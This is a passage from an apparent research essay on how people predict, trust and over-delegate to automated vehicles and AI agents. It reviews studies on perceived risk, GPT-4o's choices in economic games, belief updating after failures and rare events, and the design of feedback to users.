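### What ratings and takeovers mix together

Most researchers use questionnaires, which are cheap but can easily give distorted results. People may give the answer they think the researcher wants, misunderstand the question or adjust their opinion to fit what they have already done. Many questionnaires also measure a related concept rather than the intended one. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complain in their review *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers often confuse trust with acceptance, comfort and perceived safety.

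What people hear before a ride also affects how risky they rate it. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) gave some participants information that made automated cars seem risky and others information that made the cars seem safe. The second group tended to report less risk after the driving scenarios, whether the car had performed well or badly.

A single score also doesn't show how the feeling developed. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people short clips of motorway driving and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each. From 141,628 ratings, they reconstructed how perceived risk rose and fell over each event. Two clips could reach the same peak although one contained a brief scare and the other a long period of unease. To check the method,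 they applied it to nine simulator events in which 25 people had continuously reported their perceived risk with a handset. The reconstructed curves were off by an average of 0.29 points on a ten-point scale. The check covered only one kind of event, in which another vehicle merges and brakes hard.

Continuous ratings don't rely on people's memory. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people rode in a moving simulator and rated their comfort with a knob that went from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable). The simulated car took a bend and stopped at a stop sign in either a calm or a more dynamic style. In some runs, a pedestrian crossed at the sign.

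Comfort fell during cornering and braking, and it fell further in the dynamic style. The pedestrian made no difference in the calm style but doubled the drop in the dynamic one. Apart from the time it spent stationary, the car moved in exactly the same way with and without the pedestrian, so the extra drop can't have come from the braking forces. This comparison separates fear from physical discomfort, which the knob readings alone could not have done.

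Suggestion could still influence participants' responses with the knob. Before the later runs, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant then found the dynamic style more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that the run was identical.

Measuring fear from the body has so far been a poor substitute for asking people about it. Of the 24 people whose faces van Elburg and colleagues could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. The software classified eight of the other nine as happy, and fear was never the dominant expression. Skin conductance changes when people feel unsafe, but it changes in much the same way with motion sickness and mental effort. In the simulator events that Xiaolin He and colleagues used, people's pupils widened at about the right moments, but neither the size of that response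 nor the peak in heart rate reliably indicated how much risk they felt.

Takeovers have the advantage of being real decisions, but Walker and colleagues stress that they reflect more than trust. A driver may let the car keep driving because she is busy with something else, or take over because she knows the system well. Someone who gets ready to steer just before the car reaches its limits shows good calibration, but a simple count of takeovers would make her look distrustful. Robotaxi passengers usually can't take over.

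Paying people for correct predictions gets closest to what they believe about the system. A passenger who is frightened or carsick still earns the most by saying what she expects the car to do. An evaluator could pause a recorded drive before the turn and ask whether the car will go, how likely a crash would be if it did, and whether the passenger would want it to. Her answers show what she believes about the car, how dangerous she thinks the situation is, and what she prefers. But this method forces an answer even from people who have no idea, and their guesses look the same as firm beliefs unless the evaluator also asks how sure they are.

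### The Driver's Risk Field on a test track

Asking people is slow, so it would help to calculate from a car's movements how risky a ride will feel. In *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021) tested a model for doing this, the Driver's Risk Field, at a Nissan facility in Japan. Kolekar and two colleagues had developed the model at Delft University of Technology.

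The field is a band that extends along the path the car will take if its steering angle stays the same. It represents the driver's sense of where the car might end up. The band is strongest at the car, weakens with distance and widens further ahead, and it also widens when the car steers more sharply. Along the middle of the band, its strength at a distance of s metres is

0.04 × (s − 3v)²

where v is the speed in metres per second. It falls to zero three seconds ahead, at s = 3v. A separate map gives every point near the road a cost: 0 for the car's own lane, 250 for the oncoming lane, 500 for leaving the road and 5,000 for the parked car. The model multiplies strength by cost at each point and adds up the results to get one number for risk.

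If an obstacle is 15 metres ahead in the car's path, the strength there is 0.04 × (15 − 30)² = 9 at 10 metres per second and 0.04 × (15 − 45)² = 36 at 15 metres per second. Increasing the speed by half therefore quadruples the obstacle's contribution to risk. Because the band has width, a van parked just outside the lane or a kerb that the car passes closely also adds to the risk.

Eight Nissan test drivers, all men, each drove an electric Nissan Leaf round the track five times. On another day, the car drove them round twelve times by itself. The track had nine curved sectors, one with a parked van and two with right-angle intersections. Nissan's safety committee ruled out a handset because it wanted the drivers free to take control at any moment, so the researchers asked them to think aloud instead. They marked a sector as risky if the driver took over or said something like "close to the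 curb" or "scary", and otherwise counted silence as not risky.

In the manual laps, the model's predictions correlated fairly well with how the drivers steered (0.69) and slowed down (0.64). In the automated laps, the share of sectors that drivers marked as risky rose with the model's risk estimate. A fitted curve explained 98% of the variation in the curved sectors and 59% at the parked van. The sharpest bend got a low estimate because the car slowed down for it, while two gentler bends got high estimates because the car went close to the kerb, which drivers also complained about.

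The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because Kolekar and colleagues fitted the curve to 14 averages. They grouped 855 passes through curved sectors into 14 levels of estimated risk and averaged the drivers' reactions at each level. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between drivers and between laps, so the model could fit almost perfectly and still often be wrong about what one driver would say about one bend. However, they set the model's parameters using one test driver's manual laps and didn't adjust them for each participant, which makes the result more impressive.

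The results at the intersections were inconclusive. The estimate never got high there, yet several drivers complained or took over. The model counts only physical objects, and an empty intersection has few of them, but people slow down because traffic might appear. The current model would be of little use for judging how a left turn feels. The study also compared the model with drivers' feelings, not with the real chance of a collision, so a developer could use it to find manoeuvres that will alarm people but not to determine whether the alarm is justified.

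The researchers had planned to compare six ways of controlling the car, including a safer version of their own model. They dropped the comparison because the car failed to reproduce the planned speeds and positions on the track. The comparison could have shown whether drivers can tell a bolder controller from a more cautious one.

### Wrong on average, or unable to tell systems apart

People can misjudge a system's caution in two ways that need different corrections. Bias is the average difference between what a person expects and what systems do. Resolution, a term that Lee and See use for trust, is how well a person's expectations distinguish between systems that really differ. Here are the shortest gaps that three imaginary cars will accept, and what two passengers expect:

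| Car | Shortest gap it accepts | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4 seconds | 5 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Average | 6 seconds | 7 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Cautious | 8 seconds | 9 seconds | 6 seconds |

Ana has a bias of one second, because she thinks every car is more cautious than it is, but her resolution is perfect. Telling her to subtract a second would correct her expectations. Ben has no bias, because his errors cancel out, but he also has no resolution. He will be surprised by a 4-second gap in the bold car, and he may take over needlessly in the cautious one. No single correction to his expectations would help him, yet he would appear perfectly calibrated in a survey that reported only average expectations.

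People can have good resolution when they feel the difference between driving styles. After the first two runs in van Elburg and colleagues' simulator, 31 of the 32 participants correctly said which had been calm and which dynamic. When the researchers later mixed up the order, everyone was right in the runs with a pedestrian and 25 were right in those without. This was an easy test, because participants knew that there were exactly two styles and could feel the difference in their seats, which people who delegate to a software agent cannot do. The test also did not measure their bias, since someone can know which car takes more risk without knowing how much risk either one takes.

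### Predicting a chatbot's wagers

The most thorough measurement of what people expect of a system's preferences comes from economics. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an online experiment run in January 2025 with 300 people in the United States. Participants first made nine choices of their own, in random order, about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy. They earned tokens, worth a tenth of a cent each, based on their choices.

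They then learned that an AI chatbot had faced the same problems, plus a tenth they hadn't seen, on behalf of a busy human user. They read the chatbot's exact instructions and predicted its average answer to each problem. A prediction within 10% of the actual average earned 100 tokens, or 10 cents. The chatbot was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, though participants didn't know that. They got no feedback until the end.

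The averages, rounded, were:

| Problem | People's own choice | Prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake from 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Stake from 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days to prefer over 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
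| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, with the gift doubled on the way | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, with the gift halved on the way | 28 | 30 | 39 |
| Gift from 200 tokens (prediction only) | – | 62 | 96 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

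In all nine problems that allow the comparison, people's predictions were close to their own choices and far from GPT-4o's. In the two wagers, people expected the AI to stake three times as much as it did on the first gamble and about a fifth less than it did on the second.

Each token staked returns 1.05 tokens on average in the first gamble and 1.25 in the second. GPT-4o staked 12% of its tokens on the first and 62% on the second, while people expected it to stake 36% and 48%. They guessed too high on the first gamble and too low on the second, so the results don't show that people consistently think AI is bolder or more timid than it is. People expected its stake to rise by 12 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the actual 50-point increase and close to the 14-point increase in their own stakes.

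A single, mild aversion to risk could explain both of GPT-4o's wagers. A player who values ending up with w tokens at w to the power 0.75 would stake about 10 tokens on the first gamble and 124 on the second. This fit could be a coincidence, since there are only two wagers and GPT-4o's figures are averages over many possible answers. But it shows that a system can bet little in one situation and a lot in another with the same risk attitude. A user who labelled the system "cautious" after seeing only the first wager would have been badly surprised by the second.

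Kevin He and colleagues summarise the error in each problem with a measure they call relative prediction accuracy. If P is the average prediction, Y the AI's average choice and X people's average choice, then

relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

It equals 1 if the prediction matches the AI, 0 if it matches people, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. For the first wager, the unrounded figures give

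1 − |36.48 − 11.77| / (|36.48 − 11.77| + |36.48 − 31.99|) = 1 − 24.71/29.20 ≈ 0.154

The second wager scores 0.161, and all nine problems score between 0.08 and 0.20. Every 95% confidence interval lies below 0.5. Before collecting any data, the researchers registered a plan, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), that committed them to this measure and to GPT-4o as the model, so they didn't pick the measure to suit the results.

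The measure ignores direction, though, which makes people's predictions in the first wager look better than they were. A prediction of 29, slightly closer to the AI's figure than people's own average of 32, would also have scored 0.154. The actual prediction of 36 was farther from the AI's figure than 32 was, so participants as a group would have predicted GPT-4o better by giving their own average choice.

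### Two kinds of projection

Anthropomorphic projection means expecting a system to choose as people on average would. The low accuracy scores are evidence of it, and a second experiment supports this reading. In September 2025, Kevin He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of an AI's. The participants predicted stakes of 33 and 84 tokens on the two wagers, close to the 31 and 85 that people actually staked. The first group seems to have applied a fairly accurate idea of human behaviour to an AI that behaved differently.

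When researchers ask people directly, however, people describe AI as very unlike a human. *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*, by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, summarises studies in which participants rated how AI and a typical human make decisions, on a scale from feeling to reason that ran up to 9. They gave AI 8.35 and the human 4.33. The two findings are compatible, because someone who believes that AI reasons coldly could still expect it to stake all its tokens for the higher average payoff or very few for safety. Researchers therefore have good reason to ask people to predict particular choices, since a general opinion about AI may have little effect on what people expect it to do.

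Self-projection means expecting a system to choose as one would oneself. To measure it, the researchers fitted a line relating participants' predictions to their own choices in the same problem. The slopes were 0.37 for the first wager and 0.44 for the second. On the first wager, participants who staked 10 tokens more than others predicted, on average, that the AI would stake 3.7 tokens more. People don't always choose carefully, and this noise makes the slopes too shallow. When the researchers used each person's other wager to correct for it, the slopes rose to 0.49 and 0.50.

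Participants might have predicted the AI's choices by repeating their own remembered answers. The problem about giving away part of 200 tokens tested this, because nobody had made that choice before predicting the AI's. Those who had been generous in the other sharing problems still expected the AI to be more generous, while their wagers were much more weakly related to this prediction. They seem to have projected a trait, such as generosity or boldness, onto the AI rather than repeated a remembered number.

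All 300 participants were predicting the same fixed number, so the large differences between the bold and the timid can't have reflected any difference in the AI. Still, a person who knows nothing about a chatbot might reasonably treat her own choice as one clue to what a system trained on human writing will do. The slopes for predicting other people were about the same, at 0.33 and 0.36, so self-projection may have little to do with AI as such. It is also an average tendency, and *People's perception of others' risk preferences*, a separate lottery experiment, found that individuals vary considerably in how they see other people's risk preferences relative to their own.

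Experience with AI made no clear difference. Participants who used it at least two days a week and those who paid for a subscription didn't project significantly less than the others, and they didn't predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately. Someone can use a chatbot every day to write emails without learning how it handles risky choices. Taking longer over a prediction helped slightly at most.

The result for anthropomorphic projection depends on the model. The researchers also put the problems to three other models of the time, and their average stakes varied enormously:

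| Model | First wager (of 100) | Second wager (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 123 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 100 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 32 | 100 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 100 | 119 |
| *What people predicted* | *36* | *97* |

For the second wager, the prediction of 97 was far off for GPT-4o but nearly right for two other models. All four models are now old. Most of the models in the November 2026 rescue study were close to risk-neutral, and a strictly risk-neutral system would stake everything on both gambles, so people's predictions would be far too low for both. Kevin He and colleagues do not claim that newer models will differ from people as GPT-4o did. They expect self-projection to last longer than that difference, because people with different preferences will still make different predictions about the same system.

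An agent that adapts to its user requires a different measurement. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes a lottery experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. One AI agent tried to predict each participant's choices from a description the participant had written of their own preferences, and another tried to predict them from the participant's past choices. Participants guessed how many choices each agent would predict correctly and decided which kind of information an agent acting for them should have. Comparing the guesses with the agents' actual scores shows whether people know how well an adapted agent predicts their choices.

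### From projection to over-delegation

Mistaken beliefs about an AI do harm only when someone acts on them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people who believed more strongly in an AI's accuracy were much more likely to hand decisions over to it. Kevin He and colleagues modeled mathematically how projection would affect delegation, though they didn't observe delegation in their experiment.

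The model is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a driver has to settle on a following distance. The best distance for an average person depends on the weather and traffic, and varies around its usual value with a variance of 1 (in seconds squared). This driver always wants 1.5 seconds more than the average person does. Her loss is the square of the difference between the distance she gets and the one she would ideally have. She has three options:

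- Set a fixed distance without checking the conditions. She allows for her own preference but not for the conditions, so her expected loss is their variance, 1.
- Study the conditions and set the right distance herself. Her only loss is the effort, which the model calls the attention cost.
- Delegate to the car. Assume that it reads the conditions perfectly but serves the average person. It will always be 1.5 seconds short of what she wants, so her loss is 1.5² = 2.25.

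She should never delegate. But suppose her self-projection is 0.5, close to the corrected slopes in the experiment. She then believes that the car will go halfway towards her own preference and be only 0.75 seconds short, for an expected loss of 0.75² ≈ 0.56. That is less than the loss of 1 from the fixed distance, so she delegates whenever studying the conditions would mean a loss of more than 0.56. She over-delegates, because her actual loss is 2.25.

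A driver with more unusual preferences can do better. Someone who wants 2.5 seconds more than average, with the same self-projection, expects the car to be 1.25 seconds short, a loss of about 1.56. She therefore sets the distance herself and loses no more than 1. With these numbers, the people who delegate when they never should are those whose preferences differ from the average by between 1 and 2 seconds. The car suits them badly, but their preferences are close enough to the average that they don't notice. People closer to the average are sometimes right to delegate, but they do it too often.

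The car's skill matters as well. If conditions varied more, with a variance of 4, the fixed distance would give the first driver a loss of 4. She would then be better off delegating, even though the car would still be 1.5 seconds short. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues more generally that an agent's competence can outweigh its misalignment. It also proves that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment when the agent faces the same problems as the person.

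A better-aligned system can leave the first driver worse off. Assume now that the car also departs from what the average person would want, too close in some conditions and too far back in others, so that the departures cancel out over time. Because of anthropomorphic projection, she expects these departures to be only half as large as they are, which means that she counts only a quarter of the loss they cause. With the variance back at 1, and studying the conditions too much trouble, three versions of the car would affect her like this:

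| Car | Average squared departure from what people want | Loss she expects from delegating | What she does | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06 | Sets a fixed distance | 1 |
| Improved | 1 | 0.25 + 0.56 = 0.81 | Delegates | 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 |
| Perfect for the average person | 0 | 0.56 | Delegates | 2.25 |

The improvement hurts her because she wouldn't delegate to the original car but does delegate to the improved one, which is better in every respect but still not good enough for her. If she had delegated to both cars, or to neither, the improvement couldn't have hurt her. Kevin He and colleagues prove that this can happen to people with average preferences, though they stop losing out once the system's departures are small enough. For this driver, a fixed distance would be better than even a car that was perfect for the average person.

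The model can produce over-delegation but not under-delegation, because it assumes that projection makes a system look at least as well matched to the user as it is. It therefore leaves out people such as a driver who wrongly believes that all automated cars tailgate and so keeps decisions she ought to hand over. The model also treats delegation as one decision that the user cannot revise. A driver whose car keeps following too closely would notice within minutes and could change the setting, but someone who lets an agent invest her savings might not discover how much risk it takes until the market falls.

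## Correcting the error through experience and feedback

Experience corrects some expectations much sooner than others. A driver who wrongly expects her automated car to drive cautiously in traffic will probably notice within a few trips, but if she is wrong about how likely it is to crash, she may drive it for a decade without finding out. People also don't always draw the right lesson from experience.

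### How fast belief should change

A standard way to model learning treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of imaginary past observations. If she thinks that something happens a share m of the time, and her belief is worth n observations, one more observation should move it by

(outcome − m) / (n + 1)

where the outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. A firm belief has a large n and so moves slowly.

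A passenger might think her car will accept a 5-second gap 30% of the time, and be as sure of this as if she had seen it face four such gaps. If she then watches it face ten and accept eight, perhaps over a week of commuting, her estimate should rise to (0.3 × 4 + 8)/(4 + 10), or about 66%.

She learns far more slowly from rare events. In the next table, she tries to tell a cautious car from a bold one. She starts with even odds, and everything she sees favors the cautious one. The rates are invented, and the last row repeats the earlier calculation about crash-free miles.

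| What she watches | Cautious car | Bold car | What would make her 95% sure it is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-second gaps | Accepts 20% | Accepts 80% | 3 refused gaps in a row |
| Close calls | 2 per 1,000 miles | 20 per 1,000 miles | 164 miles without one |
| Serious crashes | 1 per million miles | 10 per million miles | 327,000 miles without one |

Each refused gap multiplies the odds by four, while a mile without a crash barely changes them. She can learn 2,000 times as fast from close calls as from crashes, provided that a close call is equally likely to end in a crash in either car. She learns fastest from the gaps, but only about how the car behaves, not how safe it is.

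### How people learn from a system that works

People learn more slowly than the formula requires. In the experiment behind *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 Americans worked with a simulated AI assistant scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. For each of ten problems per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and said how likely the AI was to get the next one right. Their beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. A passenger learning at that rate would finish the ten gaps at 48% instead of 66%.

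Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. The paper treats this as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. If all I know is that the same system will do both jobs, its skill at one is some evidence of its skill at the other. In this experiment it happened to be bad evidence, just as writing good emails would be bad evidence that a chatbot can invest someone's savings well. Participants were learning about accuracy, though, and they might learn about risk attitude at a different rate.

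A single pleasant ride can increase trust substantially. For *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 30 people with no experience of automated vehicles on a 15-kilometre trip through Guangzhou, China, in late 2023. The participants rode in a driverless taxi from Pony.ai's commercial fleet. Their average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. Men also became more willing to use such taxis and pay for them, but women did not.

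Fifteen kilometres without a serious crash should raise the passenger's belief that the car is cautious from 50% to about 50.002%. That doesn't make the participants irrational, because they also learned how the car brakes and changes lanes, and that it could cross a city with nobody at the wheel. But the questionnaire mixed questions about whether they had felt safe with questions about whether the car was safer than human drivers, which they couldn't learn from the ride. It also covered complex traffic and terrible weather, although every ride took place outside the rush hour.

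The study had no comparison group, and two experimenters sat in the car, so some of the increase may reflect politeness. All the rides went smoothly, so we can't tell what effect a failure on the first ride would have.

Watching an algorithm perform can also outweigh what people have heard about it. In the experiment in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, some of the 70 participants heard a claim that self-driving cars crash more than twice as often as human-driven ones. Others heard that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, and a third group heard nothing. Before the participants watched any driving, this information explained about 43% of the variation in their trust. They then watched one video of an automated car driving flawlessly and another of a car that couldn't get through a construction zone. After the videos, the earlier information no longer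 made a significant difference to trust, which averaged between 5.1 and 5.4 out of 7 in all three groups after the good drive and between 3.2 and 3.5 after the bad one.

One video is much weaker evidence about crash rates than accurate statistics. But participants may have been rating only the drive they had just watched, in which case they were right to ignore the statistics. Seeing both videos also made the contrast hard to miss.

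Unlike these studies, *Examining profiles for robotic risk assessment* (Bridgwater, Giuliani and colleagues, 2020) varied how much risk the system accepted. In it, 40 people supervised a robot in a virtual nuclear facility. The robot could be risk-averse, risk-neutral, risk-seeking or programmed to take risks as people do. Participants watched it make a decision, could question it about its choice, and then accepted or changed the decision. Their pay depended on performance.

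Participants trusted the risk-seeking robot significantly less than the others. The researchers had proposed that people would trust a robot more if it approached risk as humans do, but they found no significant difference in trust between that robot and the risk-averse and risk-neutral ones. Either people failed to notice how those three differed, or they noticed and didn't mind. A prediction task would have distinguished between these explanations. With 40 participants, the study could also have missed a modest difference. The results suggest that operators will trust a robot less if it takes far too many risks, but their trust may not help them much in choosing among the others.

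### Trust after a failure

In two German simulator experiments, participants reported their trust in an automated car after each overtaking manoeuvre on a motorway. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while the car drove. Among those whose drive had no malfunction, average trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale over seven manoeuvres. For the others, the car unexpectedly stopped on the hard shoulder about halfway through. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, returned to 5.7 after one more normal manoeuvre and ended at 6.0. A routine request for the driver to take over also lowered trust briefly. A second request lowered it for longer, but the drive ended too soon afterwards to show whether trust would recover.

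Half of the 47 people in the second experiment were told beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. When the malfunction occurred, their trust hardly changed (5.75 before, 5.67 after), while trust among people without this preparation fell from 5.6 to 5.1 before recovering. Hearing about the weakness had not significantly lowered initial trust.

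The explanation probably mattered more than the practice. Everyone in the first experiment had also practised a stop, without an explanation, and the malfunction still reduced their trust. But each group in the second experiment had only 11 to 13 people, and the malfunction was about as harmless as possible.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, recorded both what drivers did and what they said. Forty people each made three 15-minute simulator drives with YouTube available on a tablet. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half their payment depended on how the drive went, though everyone received the full amount.

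| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Number of takeovers | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Drivers clearly adjusted, but the weather, the car's behaviour and the stakes had all changed together, so we can't tell from the study which of these they were responding to. If the car's steering is at fault, a driver who blames the rain will wrongly relax on the next dry day, while one who blames the steering will keep watching it.

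On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third, with no significant difference between swerves early and late in the drive. Among drivers whose car swerved early, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended and recovered fully, and they went back to their videos even sooner.

Ebinger and colleagues worry that wary drivers lose the benefits of automation while their trust recovers. I worry more that the drivers' trust recovered fully, since two such swerves in 33 kilometres would be a terrible record for any car on a real motorway. About ten minutes of good driving showed that the fault wasn't constant, but nobody had told the drivers it was gone.

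### When nothing goes wrong

Rare harms pose a different problem because most users never see one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options. Half read the odds. The others could click each of two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice for real money.

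In one problem, the first option always lost 3 points. The second lost 32 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of 3.2. The gamble was chosen by 36% of the students who had read the odds and 72% of those who had clicked the buttons.

Many of the students had seen too few outcomes. The typical student clicked about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button, and a one-in-ten loss has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven clicks. All 12 students who saw the big loss at less than its true rate chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at or above that rate. Across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome at less than its true rate.

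Students also gave more weight to recent clicks. The average results from the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, while those from the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event is seldom among the most recent results, so even someone who has seen it gives it less weight.

In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) argue that this underweighting is not fully explained by people having seen too few rare events. Under either explanation, we would expect a driver who has never had a crash to give crashes too little weight, but the difference matters more for training. If people lack only a representative sample, a simulator can supply one, but if they also discount the rare events they have seen, they will need reminders.

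Knowing the odds at the start offers limited protection. When people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to begin with the sure loss but favour the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. A warning in the owner's manual could lose its effect in the same way after a few uneventful trips. A serious crash is far rarer than the losses in these experiments, so nearly every driver is like the student who never saw the loss.

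### When people see mistakes

Frequent, visible mistakes can push people the other way. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments in which people could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person, usually themselves. In the first, 361 people used application forms to predict how business students had performed. Before betting, some saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither.

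The model's average error was about 23 percentile points and the participants' was about 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The same happened in a task about air travel, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better.

People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. Seeing the model's results reduced confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors reduced confidence in the person in only one. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was about 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. The lower figure was roughly equal to people's confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident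 in both still bet on the human.

This result is consistent with the finding that people update their beliefs at half speed, because a modest loss of confidence is enough to change a choice when the two options are close and people favour themselves in a tie.

Trust recovered in the simulators, but people abandoned the model here. This may be because Dietvorst and colleagues asked for one choice that covered all the remaining forecasts, whereas the simulated car kept driving and people kept watching it. A person who stops using a system also stops collecting evidence that might change her mind, so unjustified distrust can last indefinitely. Someone with unjustified trust keeps using the system until something goes wrong.

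People are more likely to underweight a danger when the harm is rare, close calls are hard to see, and they learn only from their own trips. They are more likely to abandon a good system when its mistakes are frequent, obvious and unexplained, and they could do the job themselves. The same car can meet both sets of conditions. Its owner sees it hesitate oddly at junctions every day and may switch it off for that reason. She may leave its short following distance unchanged because the danger almost never shows.

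*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly. This control may keep them using a better system long enough to learn about it, though it doesn't make their expectations more accurate.

### What feedback should contain

Some drivers deliberately test how an automated car behaves. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* (Momen, de Visser and colleagues, 2023) is a study of recorded conversations among 50 people who rode in groups of two or three round the US Air Force Academy in a Tesla Model X using Autopilot. In 10 of the 18 groups, the driver tested whether the car could handle a particular traffic situation. Conversations in 17 groups revealed feelings of vulnerability or high risk. The researchers had asked drivers to explore the car's features, so owners may experiment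 less with their own cars. Testing is a good way to learn what a car does, but it is dangerous to test on a public road whether the car will stop for a pedestrian.

A developer could supply the evidence more safely. It should report near misses first, because they provide much more information per mile than crashes. A monthly report might show an owner that her car came within 1.5 seconds of a collision four times in 800 miles, that other drivers caused three of these events, and how often such near misses happen to people driving the same roads. Four events are too few to show much, so the report should also give the near-miss rate for all cars with the same software and settings.

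A list of close calls may frighten people away from a car that is safer than they are. The comparison with human drivers should help, but we shouldn't expect too much from it. Many participants in *Algorithm Aversion* still bet on themselves even though they could see that the model was outperforming them.

Feedback should also give the reason for a manoeuvre. If the car waited because a parked van blocked its sensors, its owner learns something about those sensors. If it detected the van's driver about to open his door and left extra room, she learns about its caution.

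Simulation can make rare events common enough to learn from if each run starts at the moment something goes wrong. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently once every 10,000 miles. The developer simulates this 1,000 times at each of two following distances and finds 40 collisions at the short distance and 4 at the long one. An owner could watch a small, representative sample of these runs, most of which would end without a collision. She should then see how often such collisions would happen on the road, which is once every 250,000 miles at the short distance and once every 2.5 million at the long one.

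She needs both the runs and the rates. The runs alone would make a collision seem imminent, and if she saw only the rates, a few calm weeks could lead her to discount them. Because people give more weight to recent experience, she should probably see some runs again every few months. None of the experiments described here tested this combination, so its effect on people's expectations is a guess, though a reasonable one.

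### Experience with last month's car

Learning from experience and feedback depends on the system staying the same. Waymo has made its cars drive more assertively, and a software update ended Tesla's rolling stops. The public accounts of Waymo's shift don't include a figure for how much smaller a gap in traffic its cars now accept.

The November 2026 recall was also a software update. According to Hogan, Waymo had suspended freeway trips nationwide that week, but its taxis stayed in service on other roads. When they return to freeways, they will be running different software from what passengers experienced on earlier freeway trips.

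Her old observations can then mislead her. Say she has watched her car face 100 five-second gaps and accept 20 of them. An update raises the true rate to 50%, and the car accepts 10 of the next 20. If she treats all 120 observations alike, she will expect it to accept 30/120, or 25%. If she counts each old observation as a tenth of a new one, she gets (2 + 10)/(10 + 20), or 40%, which is much closer. A newcomer who had seen only the last 20 gaps would estimate 10/20, or 50%, which matches the true rate.

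After an update that makes a car take more risks, its most experienced users may be the worst informed. They will eventually notice the change in everyday manoeuvres, though more slowly than they should if they learn at half speed, but they won't notice a change in the crash rate. Ebinger and colleagues told their drivers that each drive used a different version of the automation so that they would treat the drives as separate. They don't report whether this worked, and the carry-over between tasks in the AI-assistant experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

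Many updates don't change the driving style, so discarding all past experience after each one would waste useful evidence. How much to discount that experience depends on what changed, which usually only the developer can find out. The developer could run the old and new versions through the same simulated junctions and tell users if the accepted gaps or following distances differ. If the car has a modular planner, engineers may be able to predict which behaviours a change will affect. With an end-to-end network, retraining to fix one problem could alter other behaviours, so they would need to repeat all the tests.

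Past experience can mislead in a new place, even when the software is the same. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep encountering situations they have no script to handle. A passenger from Phoenix who takes her first Waymo in another city can still rely on much of what she knows about how it brakes and changes lanes, but she should be less sure how it will handle a street layout, a kind of weather or a local driving habit that is new to both her and the car.

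## Correcting the error by disclosing, explaining and demonstrating

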